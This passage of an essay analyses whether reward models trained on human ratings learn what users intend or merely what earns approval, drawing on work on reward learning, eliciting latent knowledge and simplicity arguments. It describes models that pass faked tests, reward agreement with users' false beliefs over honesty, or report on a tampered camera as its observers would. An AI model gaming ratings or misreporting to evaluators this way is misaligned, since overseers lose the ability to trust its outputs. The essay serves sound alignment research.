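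Another of their examples is much like the faked tests. An evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. Since she never thinks she is looking at a security hole, her ratings are compatible with any attitude toward them, and a learner might conclude that she likes them. If she notices a security hole in a fifth piece, her rating of it resolves the ambiguity, even though she still misses the first one. In real data, one such case wouldn't be enough, because ratings are noisy and a learner seldom knows what the evaluator noticed.

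Lang and Forré also mention a trivial model that fits any judge. Its only feature is "goodness", and it records how much goodness each output has and how much the judge believes it has. They set the model aside because anyone who knew the true amounts would have nothing left to infer. But predicting approval requires only the amount the judge believes is there, which for persons A and B is the stored 0.9.

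They don't expect anyone to write down a judge's beliefs exactly. They proved that a broader model also works if it can express everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They tentatively suggest building one from the internal representations of a large pretrained model. This would require the pretrained model to represent what people care about in a way that also lets one read off their beliefs, which they assume in their mathematics but don't show to be true.

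### Means mixed with ends

Judges also have beliefs about what will happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) models a person choosing between two stretches of activity that both stop before the final outcome. Her choice depends on what she has already gained in each and what she expects to gain afterwards. A user who compares two half-finished shipping programs would prefer the one she thinks will be easier to finish.

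In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. Both explanations predict the same choice at the next meal, but an assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them and look for healthier ice cream if she doesn't.

Marklund and colleagues proved that the standard method of reward learning can fail to make this distinction. Suppose people compare single steps and consider what they expect to follow, while the method assumes that they respond only to the immediate reward. With enough data, the learned reward for each state then equals its long-run value plus a constant. This learned reward accounts for every choice, but it treats everything that leads to a good outcome as good in itself. When people compare longer stretches, the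 method learns a mixture of immediate reward and long-run value.

A small environment shows how harmful this can be. It has three states: a waiting state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1 and a goal worth a large amount M. An agent that tries to leave the waiting state has a small chance of succeeding at each step. Once it leaves, it passes through the stepping stone to the goal, then returns to the waiting state. If M is 100 and the chance of leaving is 1 percent, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step.

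Now suppose the learned reward gives the stepping stone 5 instead of −1, because people like to see the agent get there. Staying there earns 5 per step according to the learned reward, while going around earns about 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues proved that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, causes this if the goal is valuable enough and the waiting state is hard enough to leave.

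They see a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which researchers trained an agent on a learned reward. The player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung.

A coding assistant could get stuck in the same way. If users approve of each new test because they expect it to help produce a working program, an assistant trained on their approval might keep adding tests and never finish the calculator. But the proof about slight mixing covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real settings. The result about learned rewards matters more for the necessity claim, because it describes a predictor that predicts the choices correctly without any record of what people want for its own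 sake.

### Why simplicity doesn't identify the wants

All of these methods for recovering a judge's values need some information about her beliefs or about how she chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without such information, a learner can't work out her wants and beliefs together by looking for the simplest explanation of everything she does.

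One approach is to split a person's policy (what she does in every situation) into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her reasoning, including her biases and false beliefs. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her policy if the planner turns that reward function into exactly that policy.

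Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an observer already knows a person's entire policy, so watching her for longer would teach the observer nothing. The observer would predict perfectly when she would give a thumbs up. But any reward function is compatible with her policy, because one possible planner (a mapping from reward functions to policies) ignores the reward function and always produces what she actually does.

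The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair. Three absurd pairs turn out to be very simple:

| Planner | Reward function | What this would mean for the shipping user |
|---|---|---|
| Produces her actual behavior whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and clicks out of habit |
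| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 otherwise | She wants to click thumbs up at green marks for its own sake |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 otherwise | She hates clicking thumbs up at green marks and always does what she hates |

All three absurd pairs are short because one can build each from the policy with a few extra instructions. Suppose the policy takes a million bits to describe and the extra instructions take 200. Each absurd pair then takes at most 1,000,200 bits. No compatible pair can take fewer than about 999,800, because running its planner on its reward function gives back the policy, and the instructions for that also take about 200 bits. The absurd pairs are therefore within about 400 bits of the simplest compatible pair.

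We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible pair of planner and reward function from its opposite, because the opposite takes only a few more bits to describe. Suppose the user wants a working program and chooses reasonably well given what she believes. If we reverse the sign of her reward function and make the planner reverse it back, the new pair describes someone who wants a broken program but whose mistakes lead her to make the same clicks.

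Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both within and across cultures, about which behavior is rational, and the same person may answer differently if the order of the questions changes. Splitting a person's behavior into wants and mistakes would therefore add information that isn't in the behavior itself.

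The conjecture matters more than the proof for the necessity claim. The planner in the first absurd pair has to reproduce the whole policy, and the shortest way to do that might be to calculate what the user wants and believes and then work out her click. The planner would then contain a model of her intent, even though it formally ignores rewards. But if one could easily extract a sensible pair from the shortest description of the policy, that pair would be almost as short as the description. If the conjecture is true, the sensible pair is not that short, so the most compact perfect predictor of a person doesn't contain a neatly separated account of her wants.

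The results also depend on the programming language used to measure length. A language could be designed to encode the sensible pair as "00". Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, one that can express their extra instructions briefly, and they acknowledge that what counts as reasonable is an open problem. A network also learns from limited data with limited computing power, so it may not find anything close to the shortest program.

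One reply to their argument is that a learner could first build a model that predicts people, then learn what they want from examples labeled "this is what she wanted", rather than extracting wants from unlabeled behavior. People learn many fuzzy categories this way. An apprentice baker learns what overproofed dough is because someone points it out a dozen times, not because the concept follows from the simplest theory of dough. She and her teacher will still be unsure about some loaves. On this view, human behavior has no uniquely best division into a planner and a reward function because people don't consistently pursue a reward function. As the learner sees more labeled examples, its own preferences among explanations would matter less.

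The reply seems right about how one could find the concept, but it doesn't support the necessity claim. It adds labels to a predictor that already works, which implies that prediction alone didn't identify the wants. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree that something extra is needed, which they call a normative assumption. This is an assumption about what people want or how rational they are that observation can't supply. They think people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want. Labels could convey these assumptions.

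A language model gets many labels of this kind in pretraining. People constantly write "I was trying to", "what she really wanted was" and "he only said yes because he thought". To predict such sentences, a model has to learn how people talk about wants, including when they distinguish a want from a mistake. A user's account of her wants can still be wrong or incomplete. Person A might write "I want these five tests to pass", and a learner that treated that as all she wanted would classify the faked code as a success.

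### A simulation of every molecule

In the essay *Alignment By Default*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a more extreme example of prediction without a usable account of wants. He imagines a computer model that simulates every molecule in some human beings and so could predict anything they do, including every rating they give. The simulation would contain all the information about their values, just as their bodies do. But to use those values, for instance as a target for another system, someone would still have to specify which patterns of molecules amount to valuing something. Wentworth concludes that "predictive power alone is not sufficient to define human values".

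He means people's values in general, which are broader than what a user wants from a program, but the same reasoning applies to person A. The simulation calculates forces and positions until her finger presses the thumbs up. It never uses "she wants a working program" as an input to the next step, so it doesn't represent her intent in the sense of a pattern that later computation can use, yet it predicts her perfectly. If the claim is that every possible predictor must first model intent, the simulation is a counterexample.

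It is much weaker evidence about actual networks, as Wentworth argues. A molecular model of a forest has the same problem with trees, since nothing in it is labeled "tree". Yet neural networks trained only to predict often do have a simple internal signal for trees, such as the activity of one neuron. Wentworth attributes this to trees being a natural abstraction, a summary of the world that many different learners are expected to arrive at because it is useful for many predictions. A network with limited capacity needs such summaries because, unlike a simulation that tracks every molecule, it can't carry all the details from one prediction to the next. He thought it more likely than not that such networks would also have a simple signal for human values, though he was less sure of this than he was about trees, because values are properties of people and not objects in their own right.

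The simulation and the two-user example predict approval without modeling intent for different reasons. The simulation is so detailed that it never needs a summary of what A wants. The predictor that stores 0.9 has too little variety in its data for such a summary to help. Neither reason applies to a pretrained language model, because its data is very varied and it has far too little capacity to simulate molecules.

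### Honest answers and the judge's beliefs

Even if a model has separate information about the facts and about what a judge believes, training still has to determine which of them its answers follow. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies this with causal influence diagrams, graphs that show how facts, decisions and scores affect one another. In one example, developers train a model to say whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. All her labels in the training data are right, so a model that reports whether the code is correct and a model that reports what she would say give the same answers in training. Their answers differ only on code with faults too subtle for her to detect.

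Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value that the model itself considers most probable. A model that gives the evaluator's best guess instead is an "evaluation simulator". They proved two results about it:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every robustly capable model will be an evaluation simulator. "Robustly capable" means that it does as well as possible on the training objective under every change in circumstances.
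- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This holds for any training method that is indifferent between models that do equally well in training.

The shipping user's clicks fall under the first result if she regularly approves of faked code.

The proofs also assume that the model and the world contain the same variables, so the model can't have concepts that the developers lack, and that each question is unambiguously about the value of one of these variables. They further assume that the model is never wrong about what it directly observes, and that the developers' feedback can depend only on things the developers can observe. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that the shared variables and unambiguous questions leave out some of the difficulties expected with very advanced systems.

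To predict the engineer's approval, the evaluation simulator must track her beliefs but needs no variable for her wants. She always wants a correct label, so her wants don't help predict how her verdicts differ. A simulator of the shipping users would need such a variable only if some of them, like person B, wanted something other than a working program and this affected their ratings.

The second result shows only that training may produce the simulator, and it relies on a strong assumption of indifference. If training favors whichever solution is easier to learn, as the experiments with image classifiers suggest, a model might still learn honest answers from correct labels.

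## Which concept takes less to learn

If approval is intent combined with a person's mistakes, a description of approval should have to include both intent and the mistakes. Training that favors simpler concepts might then lead a model to learn intent, even if approval fits the ratings slightly better. We can check this by comparing the description lengths of the two concepts, meaning the number of bits in the shortest program that computes each.

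### Why approval isn't always the longer concept

One can write a program that predicts the shipping user's clicks by joining three smaller programs. These work out what she wants, work out what she believes about the output in front of her, and apply her judging rule, which turns wants and beliefs into clicks. If K(x) is the description length of x, then

K(approval) ≤ K(intent) + K(beliefs) + K(judging rule) + c

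where c is a constant for the instructions that join the programs. If intent takes 3,000 bits, beliefs 1,500, the rule 400 and the joining 100, approval takes at most 5,000 bits.

This is only an upper bound, because a program that predicts the clicks without using intent may be shorter. For example, a judge might ask for cover letters and approve any that are over 300 words. She wants a letter that will get her an interview, which depends on the job, the employer, her career and what recruiters like to read. A program for her intent has to cover all of this. The inequality still holds for her, but approval is by far the shorter concept because a program for it only has to count words.

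The shipping user is a milder case. Her approval doesn't depend on whether the code calculates charges or only looks them up, which makes her approval shorter to describe. Other mistakes make the description longer. For example, if she trusts code more when it comes with a confident explanation, and less on Friday afternoons, a program that predicts her approval needs extra instructions for both. Which concept takes longer to describe therefore depends on whether a judge's mistakes mostly leave considerations out or mostly add irrelevant ones.

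We can also turn the inequality around, because a program could predict her approval and then correct it for her mistakes:

K(intent) ≤ K(approval) + K(corrections) + c

For the judge of cover letters, the corrections would have to contain almost everything about what she wants, but they are short for a careful judge with one known blind spot. Suppose that for the careful judge it takes 600 bits to turn intent into approval and 400 to turn approval into intent. The shortest description of approval is then at most 600 bits longer than that of intent, and at most 400 bits shorter. So calling approval "intent with the mistakes mixed in" doesn't show that intent is simpler, because intent can also be called "approval with the mistakes taken out", which suggests that approval is simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that separating wants from mistakes adds information to a person's behavior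 also favors approval as the simpler concept.

### Counting only what a world model lacks

These description lengths assume no prior knowledge, but a pretrained model already contains a lot of information about people, software and the English language. The relevant measure for such a model is the conditional description length, K(approval | world model), which counts only the additional bits needed to specify approval.

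Conditional lengths can be very different from lengths that start from nothing. Picking one word from a dictionary with 500,000 entries takes about 19 bits, because 19 yes-or-no choices distinguish about 524,000 alternatives. The number of bits is the same whether the word's definition fills a line or a page.

In *Simplicity arguments*, Carlsmith applied this reasoning to the goals a model might acquire in training. He compared pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese aesthetic concept that is probably harder to represent. He saw little reason to think that, once a model has both concepts, pursuing one takes meaningfully more of its capacity than pursuing the other.

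He also made rough estimates for a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If such a model uses at most 1 percent of its parameters for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 of them, honesty takes up at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. A model that has to understand people needs the concept anyway, so the only extra capacity required is for using it for a new purpose. Even if the model had 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion, a 50-bit address would be enough to identify any one of them. At one parameter per bit, that address would take up one twenty-billionth of the model.

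A model might give shorter addresses to some concepts than to others. If "what she will click" were at address 1,000 and "what she wants" at address 30,000, the addresses would take about 10 and 15 bits. A learner that halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit would then favor approval over intent by 32 to 1. A few informative ratings could reverse that preference, and so could a different choice of programming language. Carlsmith was unsure when the choice of language matters, but it easily could when the gap is only five bits.

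He preferred to count the parameters a network uses for a task, since the network has a limited number and a simpler method leaves more for other tasks. Christiano used a different measure, the distance between a network's parameters before and after training. By that measure, a concept is simple for a reward model if a small change to the pretrained network makes the score depend on it. This seems closer to what happens in practice than program length does, but one can determine it only by measuring an actual network.

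All these estimates assume that the model already has the concept in a usable form. It might instead have only the relevant information, such as what the user asked for, what people in her job usually need and what shipping software does, without having combined it into an estimate of what she wants. Training on ratings would then have to teach the model to combine it, which could take thousands of bits instead of a few dozen.

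### Christiano's example of honest answers

In 2021 Christiano used conditional lengths to explain why a model might learn to imitate human answers instead of answering honestly. In his example, a model sees video from the last few days and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. Its developers train it on answers that people gave after watching what happened.

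Two kinds of model would do well in this training. An honest model translates what its world model predicts into English. An imitating model, like Friedl and colleagues' evaluation simulator, predicts which answer a person would give. Their answers differ if, say, someone blackmails Alice and the people who write the training answers don't notice.

As an illustration, Christiano assumed that the world model takes about a trillion bits, predicting human answers another 1,000, and answering honestly another 10,000. Imitation takes fewer bits because the world model already contains people, who know how to use English. An honest model has to specify separately how English relates to everything in its world model. Both models need the trillion bits, so only the 9,000-bit difference affects which one a preference for simplicity selects, even though it is tiny by comparison.

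These figures don't carry over directly to intent. The 10,000 bits are needed to translate a world model into English, but an approval predictor outputs a single score and doesn't need that translation for either concept. *clarifying what elk is trying to achieve* similarly argues that honest answers are at a disadvantage because they are hard to extract from a world model, not because looking good to humans is a simpler objective.

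Christiano also proposed a way to remove the disadvantage. The learner would acquire both ways of answering, and would first settle these and half of the world model, for N/2 + 11,000 bits. It would then fill in the other half, including how people behave, but keep only versions in which both ways of answering agree on a set of reliable examples. If only one in 2^10,000 possible versions of people would use English correctly, requiring agreement saves 10,000 bits:

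(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

This takes as little to learn as imitation alone. Christiano thought the method could at best make the two equally easy to learn, and he doubted that its details would work.

The arithmetic works because honest answers and human answers carry information about each other, so a learner that has learned one needs fewer bits to learn the other. Intent and approval are related in the same way. A model that knows what the shipping user wants needs fewer bits to describe her clicks, and her clicks are evidence of what she wants. A model that has to predict her requests and complaints as well as her clicks might therefore learn both concepts in far fewer bits than the two would take separately.

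### Does pretraining supply intent?

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth estimated about a 70 percent chance that systems trained to predict would end up with a simple signal for human values in general.

Developers might then train such a system further on imperfect data about what people want, such as ratings. The system could score well by using the signal it already has, with its model of human values serving "as a proxy for our proxy", as Wentworth put it. The data must be good enough for the system to tell that human values are relevant, but too noisy for it to learn to predict the rating process instead. Wentworth wasn't sure that any data would meet both conditions, and he gave this step only a 10 to 20 percent chance even if the simple signal exists. Multiplying by the 70 percent chance that it does exist gives 7 to 14 percent, in line with his estimate of about 10 percent for the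 whole path.

To illustrate his window with invented numbers, suppose that, given the world model, it takes 20 bits to pick out intent and 320 to specify approval with all the details of how the judges rate. For the model to learn intent, the ratings have to supply roughly 20 bits of evidence for intent over unrelated concepts, but less than 300 bits for approval over intent. If the judges never made mistakes, the ratings would never supply evidence for approval over intent, and the window would stay open.

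Commenters on the post explained why a simple signal would help. One noted that a learner gets few labels but many observations. A yes-or-no label provides at most one bit, so if the user's intent takes 5,000 bits to specify from nothing, the learner needs at least 5,000 labels. If intent takes only 20 bits given what the learner already knows, a few dozen labels might be enough. Another commenter imagined someone who doesn't speak your language pointing to two power outlets in turn. You would conclude that he means power outlets and wouldn't seriously consider "places that one should avoid touching with a screwdriver", although the two outlets fit either description.

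Wentworth later clarified that he was much less sure about values than about their inputs, the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. Values vary more between cultures than ideas of what counts as a tree do. This reservation applies less to intent than to values in general. The shipping user wants a program that charges customers the right amount, and programs and charges are closer to Wentworth's inputs than to a theory of the good life.

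One reader of the post objected that a system good enough at prediction to have a concept of human values would also have concepts of what people say about their values, probably several, for different groups of people. Data from what people say would fit those concepts better, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one of them fits best. If there were 20, each with an independent 5 percent chance of fitting the data better than human values do, the chance that at least one does so would be 64 percent. Wentworth agreed and said that his 10 to 20 percent estimate basically came from this objection.

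In the shipping example, the alternatives to a signal for intent would include "she will say thanks", "she will accept this answer" and "other readers will upvote it". Each is more directly related to a click than "the program works" is. So even if Wentworth is right about the 70 percent and there is a simple signal for intent, a model might instead learn one of these other signals, which are about as simple and fit the ratings better.

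### Skade's comparison

Skade, in *What Values May an AI Learn?*, compares the two concepts more directly. He imagines a chatbot with a world model that predicts how the user will reply. A separate component, the critic, learns to predict the reward a human judge will give. The critic has access to both the world model's internal activity and the predicted reply. At first it might only check whether the user is likely to write "great" or "awesome", but it could learn more complicated rules later.

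Skade asks whether the critic would learn to reward honesty. To do so, it would need to compare the chatbot's text with what the world model treats as true. The world model probably makes this comparison already, because people react badly to statements they know to be false. But it probably also compares the text with what the user believes, which is about as simple and just as easy for the critic to use. This second comparison predicts rewards better, because a false statement that the user believes gets a good rating, so the critic would learn to reward agreement with the user's beliefs instead of honesty.

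Skade thinks "what the human wants" is at a further disadvantage because it is more complex than whether the human will like some text. He takes it to mean what the human would like if she knew all the consequences of the AI's actions. A program that predicts this has to forecast the consequences and then predict how she would react if she knew about them. A program that predicts approval only has to predict her reaction given what she knows now. On that definition, intent does not seem simpler than approval.

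The definition used here is less demanding. A model can estimate from the shipping user's request, before seeing any code, that she wants a program that charges correctly. It still has to check whether the code does what she wants, and that check may be short to describe but slow to run. For example, "Run the program on a thousand orders and compare the charges with the price list" is a short instruction that takes a lot of computation to carry out. A reward model has limited computation for each score, so it may fail to use a concept even if the concept is short to describe. This limit could be a bigger obstacle to using intent than a difference in bits, since checking for five green marks takes hardly any computation.

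Skade warns that current language models don't work like his setup. His critic starts from scratch, while language models start by generalizing from human reasoning. A reward model is somewhere in between, since developers build it by attaching a new output component to a pretrained network.

One reader of his post thought that natural abstractions would affect the world model more than the critic, because the world model has to reflect structure in the environment, while the critic is only trained to model the reward signal. Another replied that the critic depends on the world model's concepts, which makes it more likely to learn some rules than others but doesn't force it to use any particular concept. Which effect is stronger should depend on how much of the network developers train. An output component trained alone has to use signals that are already easy to read out of the network,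 but training the whole network can also develop new signals that fit the ratings better.

### Mistakes that a model can learn

Simplicity determines which of two concepts a model learns only if both fit the data about equally well. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, argues in item 20 that intent and approval don't fit equally well, because human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The explanation that best predicts their answers therefore includes those errors.

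The simplicity claim depends on the person's mistakes being compactly describable. If each mistake were different, a model would have to memorize them one by one, and approval would take very long to describe. A blind spot such as "she doesn't read code" takes few bits to describe and predicts a mistake every time someone fakes the tests. However, this comparison is about which explanation predicts answers best, and training may not find that explanation.

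*AGI Ruin* prompted *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a dialogue between Eli Tyre and Wentworth. Tyre asked what would happen if an AI got a trillion examples of situations that he would call happy. Wentworth thought the AI would form a roughly human concept of happiness even without labels. But he expected training on human ratings to make the AI act on its concept of the rating process instead, because pursuing high ratings earns more reward than pursuing human happiness when the two conflict in training.

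Wentworth also thought that ratings and happiness often differ. When he remembers a day at a theme park, the lines account for about 30 percent of his memory, although they took up 95 percent of his time. If he rated the day afterwards, he would mostly be rating the other 5 percent. Tyre asked whether the problem would disappear if the raters were omniscient. Wentworth replied that it roughly would, but that if ratings and happiness never differed in training, the data wouldn't determine which of them the AI ended up pursuing, and factors such as simplicity would matter.

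Tyre wasn't convinced that training would favor the rating process so completely. He suggested that early in training, an AI doesn't yet have a detailed model of how people rate it. It learns from individual examples that certain things are bad, and "don't hurt the humans" is a much easier generalization to learn than a theory of the raters. By the time it understands the raters well, it may already care about not hurting people. Some of that concern might survive, though he wondered whether enough further training would eventually remove it.

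Tyre's suggestion has two problems when applied to reward models. First, a detailed model of the rating process is hard to learn, but cruder versions of approval, such as "the tests are green" or Skade's "the user will say great", are easy, and a model won't necessarily learn intent before these. Lampinen and colleagues' toy networks learned the easy feature first unless the experimenters arranged otherwise. Second, a reward model starts from a network already trained on a lot of text about how people judge things, so the early period Tyre describes may be over before the first rating. The suggestion works better for intent that the model has already learned in pretraining and can use immediately. In that case, developers could try stopping training early. Skade similarly mentions stopping the critic's training before it learns to value reward directly.

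Another response is to improve the ratings. This helps, but the model could still learn to predict approval instead of intent. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (Christiano, 2021) gives two separate reasons why a model might learn to imitate human answers. The training data contains predictable errors, and the model may be able to reuse what it already has for predicting people. Better ratings remove the errors, but the model could still reuse its ability to predict people.

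*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a December 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, shows how this can go wrong. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a component called the reporter answers whether the diamond is still there. If people who watch the camera provide the training answers, the reporter can again do well by imitating their judgment. The developers might therefore ask a human operator to tamper with the camera and provide the answers himself. If he exploits a weakness that an observer wouldn't check, a reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong. But a reporter that checks every weakness a person could think of gets every training answer right and still relies on human understanding. It would fail if the system tampered with the camera in a way that no person would understand.

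A company could similarly pay programmers to look for faked tests. The approval concept would change from "she sees five green marks" to "a programmer who looks for the usual tricks finds nothing", which takes more bits to describe and agrees with intent in many more cases. In a 2021 illustration, Christiano assumed that predicting the answers of a careful labeling process like this one would take 2,000 bits, compared with 1,000 for ordinary human answers and 10,000 for honest ones. So a better judge makes approval harder to learn and less harmful, but intent may still be harder to learn than approval.

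### How many ratings would pay for approval

We can put simplicity and fit on the same scale by adding the bits needed to describe a concept to the bits needed to describe the ratings it fails to predict. Suppose that, given the world model, approval takes 5,000 more bits to describe than intent. Suppose also that 2 percent of the ratings are errors that only the approval concept predicts, and that both concepts predict the rest perfectly. These numbers are invented, and they favor the simplicity claim.

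If a predictor gives an event the probability p, recording that event takes −log₂ p bits. A learner that uses intent does best by giving a probability of 0.98 to the rating that intent implies. It needs about 0.03 bits for each rating that agrees with intent and about 5.64 bits for each error. The average is

0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 5.644 ≈ 0.14 bits

A learner that uses approval predicts every rating and needs none of these bits, so it uses about 0.14 fewer bits per rating. After about 35,000 ratings, this difference adds up to the extra 5,000 bits, and approval replaces intent as the shorter description of everything the learner has seen. In this example, that number of ratings is the upper edge of Wentworth's window.

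Noise in the ratings raises the number. If some ratings also flip at random, an error that can't be predicted from intent is easier to attribute to chance, so predicting it saves fewer bits.

| Errors only approval predicts | Ratings flipped at random | Bits saved per rating | Ratings needed to repay 5,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | 0.011 | about 440,000 |
| 2% | none | 0.14 | about 35,000 |
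| 2% | 10% | 0.049 | about 100,000 |
| 2% | 25% | 0.015 | about 320,000 |
| 10% | none | 0.47 | about 11,000 |

Real preference datasets can be larger than any of these numbers. The one from Askell and colleagues has millions of Stack Exchange pairs. Nobody knows what share of those votes are predictable errors, but if random noise were low, even 0.1 percent would be enough to offset 5,000 bits.

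The 5,000-bit difference is the most doubtful number. If the model already has both concepts from pretraining and they differ by only 50 bits, as Carlsmith's estimate might suggest, approval makes up for its extra length after about 350 ratings. If approval is the shorter concept, as it is for the judge who counts words, it has no extra length to make up for.

The calculation also assumes an ideal learner that compares complete descriptions and picks the shortest. Ordinary training instead adjusts a network a little at a time, so a network that already relies on intent might still rely on it well after the break-even point. It could also combine the two concepts by starting from intent and adding a correction for one common mistake. If a correction takes 200 bits and accounts for half of the errors, it saves about 0.06 bits per rating. The total savings would exceed those 200 bits after about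 3,300 ratings, long before the full approval concept would make up for its own length. Such a learner would move from intent to approval one correction at a time, beginning with mistakes that are common and easy to describe, such as trusting five green marks.

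## What ratings, praise and reactions teach directly

People constantly write down what they approve of, and a model can learn which features of a text go with those verdicts without estimating what anybody wanted. It may therefore never start from intent and learn approval through successive corrections. Researchers can partly measure how well approval can be predicted without modeling intent by hiding the request from an approval predictor, or swapping it for another, and checking how much worse the predictions get.

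### Approval as a ready label

Verdicts appear in text in many forms, and the person who gives one may know a lot or very little about what she got.

| Where the verdict appears | What it looks like | When the person usually gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | One to five stars, often with reasons | After using the product |
| Forum votes | Upvotes and downvotes from readers | After reading, without trying the answer |
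| Forum replies | "Thanks, that worked" | After trying the answer |
| Complaints and refund requests | "This charged my customer twice" | After something has gone wrong |
| Conversations with a chat model | Thumbs up, thumbs down, a repeated request | Often within a minute |

The later a verdict comes, the better it usually is as evidence of intent.

Pretraining rewards a model for learning all of them, because each verdict is also a word the model has to predict. The loss on a word is again −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. Suppose 10 percent of the reviews on a shopping site give one star, and one of those reviews says "broke after two days" and ends with the rating. A model that predicts from the overall percentage alone has a loss of 3.3 bits on the rating. A model that has learned what reviewers think of broken products might give one star a probability of 90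 percent, for a loss of 0.15 bits.

A model that learns to use a verdict can need even fewer links when the verdict comes first. If a site prints the star rating above the review, the rating helps a model predict many of the words below, such as "perfect" after five stars and "returned" after one. Without stars, a model can still estimate the reviewer's verdict from her first sentence and use it to predict the rest. Approval can therefore be an intervening variable too, reducing the number of links in the same way as an estimate of what she wants.

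In 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI found a variable like this in a network they had trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, using only the text. One of its 4,096 units, which they called the sentiment neuron, tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Using that unit alone, they could classify film reviews from another site with about 92 percent accuracy. When they fixed its value, the network wrote reviews with the matching sentiment.

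The sentiment neuron is good evidence that predicting text can produce a compact signal for approval without any ratings, but weaker evidence that a network can predict approval without modeling intent. "Broke after two days" is a complaint whatever the reviewer wanted, while "killed it instantly" is praise for a mousetrap and a complaint about a phone charger. A network that interprets "killed it instantly" correctly in both reviews has to represent something about why people buy mousetraps and chargers. The accuracy of one unit doesn't show whether the other 4,095 units represented this.

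### Ratings predicted from other ratings

Collaborative filtering, an older technique, predicts approval without using any text. It takes the ratings many people have given to many items and fills in the missing ones by looking for people and items with similar rating patterns. In 1994, the GroupLens project used it to predict which posts a reader would like on Usenet, an early discussion network. From 2006 to 2009, Netflix ran a contest with a million-dollar prize for improving its predictions of film ratings by 10 percent, and gave contestants more than 100 million ratings.

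One of the most successful methods in that contest, matrix factorization, gives each user and each film a short list of numbers, called hidden factors. In a simple version,

predicted rating = μ + b(user) + b(film) + p · q

Here μ is the average rating, b(user) is how generous the user is, b(film) is how well liked the film is, and p and q are the two lists. The program multiplies each number in p by its counterpart in q and adds the results. Suppose the average is 3.6, the user is generous by 0.2, and the film is better liked than most by 0.3. If p is (0.9, −0.4) and q is (0.8, 0.5), the lists contribute 0.72 − 0.20 = 0.52, and the predicted rating is 4.62. The program finds the numbers that best fit the known ratings, without any description of what the factors mean. People who inspect the factors afterward can often recognize something like "serious drama versus broad comedy".

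The list p could be called a crude form of intent, because it is an estimate of something about the user that the program works out once from her past ratings and reuses for every film. For films, it may be close to what she wants. Someone who has just watched a film knows fairly well whether she enjoyed it, so her intent and her approval rarely differ.

They differ much more for the shipping programs. The shop owner and the user who only needs something for a meeting would at first give the same ratings, so the program would give them the same list although they want different things. If both also overrate code with confident comments, p would record that error as a preference. The list has no separate entry for what a user believes, so it can't be used to predict her rating after someone tells her the tests were faked.

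The individual factors aren't unique either. If we rotate every list by 90 degrees, p becomes (0.4, 0.9) and q becomes (−0.5, 0.8). Their product is still −0.20 + 0.72 = 0.52, and every other prediction stays the same too. So we can't tell from the ratings which direction in the list is a want. It is more accurate to call the factors a compact summary of a person's approval. A predictor can benefit from modeling the judge this way without separating her wants from her mistakes.

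### Scoring a solution without its question

A reward model built on a language model can take the request as input, but it may not need the request to score a response. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics problems in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. Their reward models estimate whether a solution is correct, not whether a person will approve of it. The results still bear on approval because a judge who wanted correct answers and never made mistakes would approve only the correct solutions.

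They used four reward models. Two belong to the Skywork-o1 series and have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The other two are built on Llama 3.1 8B, and one of them learned from labels for whole solutions while the other learned from labels for individual steps. The problems came from five collections, which ranged from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad questions. For each problem, a separate language model wrote 32 solutions. Xu and colleagues then changed the input in one of six ways and measured how far the score moved:

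- They deleted the question.
- They deleted the first half of the solution's steps.
- They deleted the second half of the steps.
- They deleted every step and left only the final answer.
- They replaced the question with one from another problem.
- They replaced the numbers in the question with random ones.

With the smallest reward model, deleting the question generally changed the scores least, and leaving only the final answer changed them most. Among the changes to the question, substituting a question from another problem had a moderate effect, and random numbers had the largest, especially on GSM8K. Deleting the question also changed the reward model's ranking of competing solutions least.

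The more practical test was best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions, the reward model scores them, and researchers check whether the highest-scoring one is correct. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across four of the collections.

| Reward model | N | No selection | Full input | Question deleted | Second half of steps deleted | Question from another problem |
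|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
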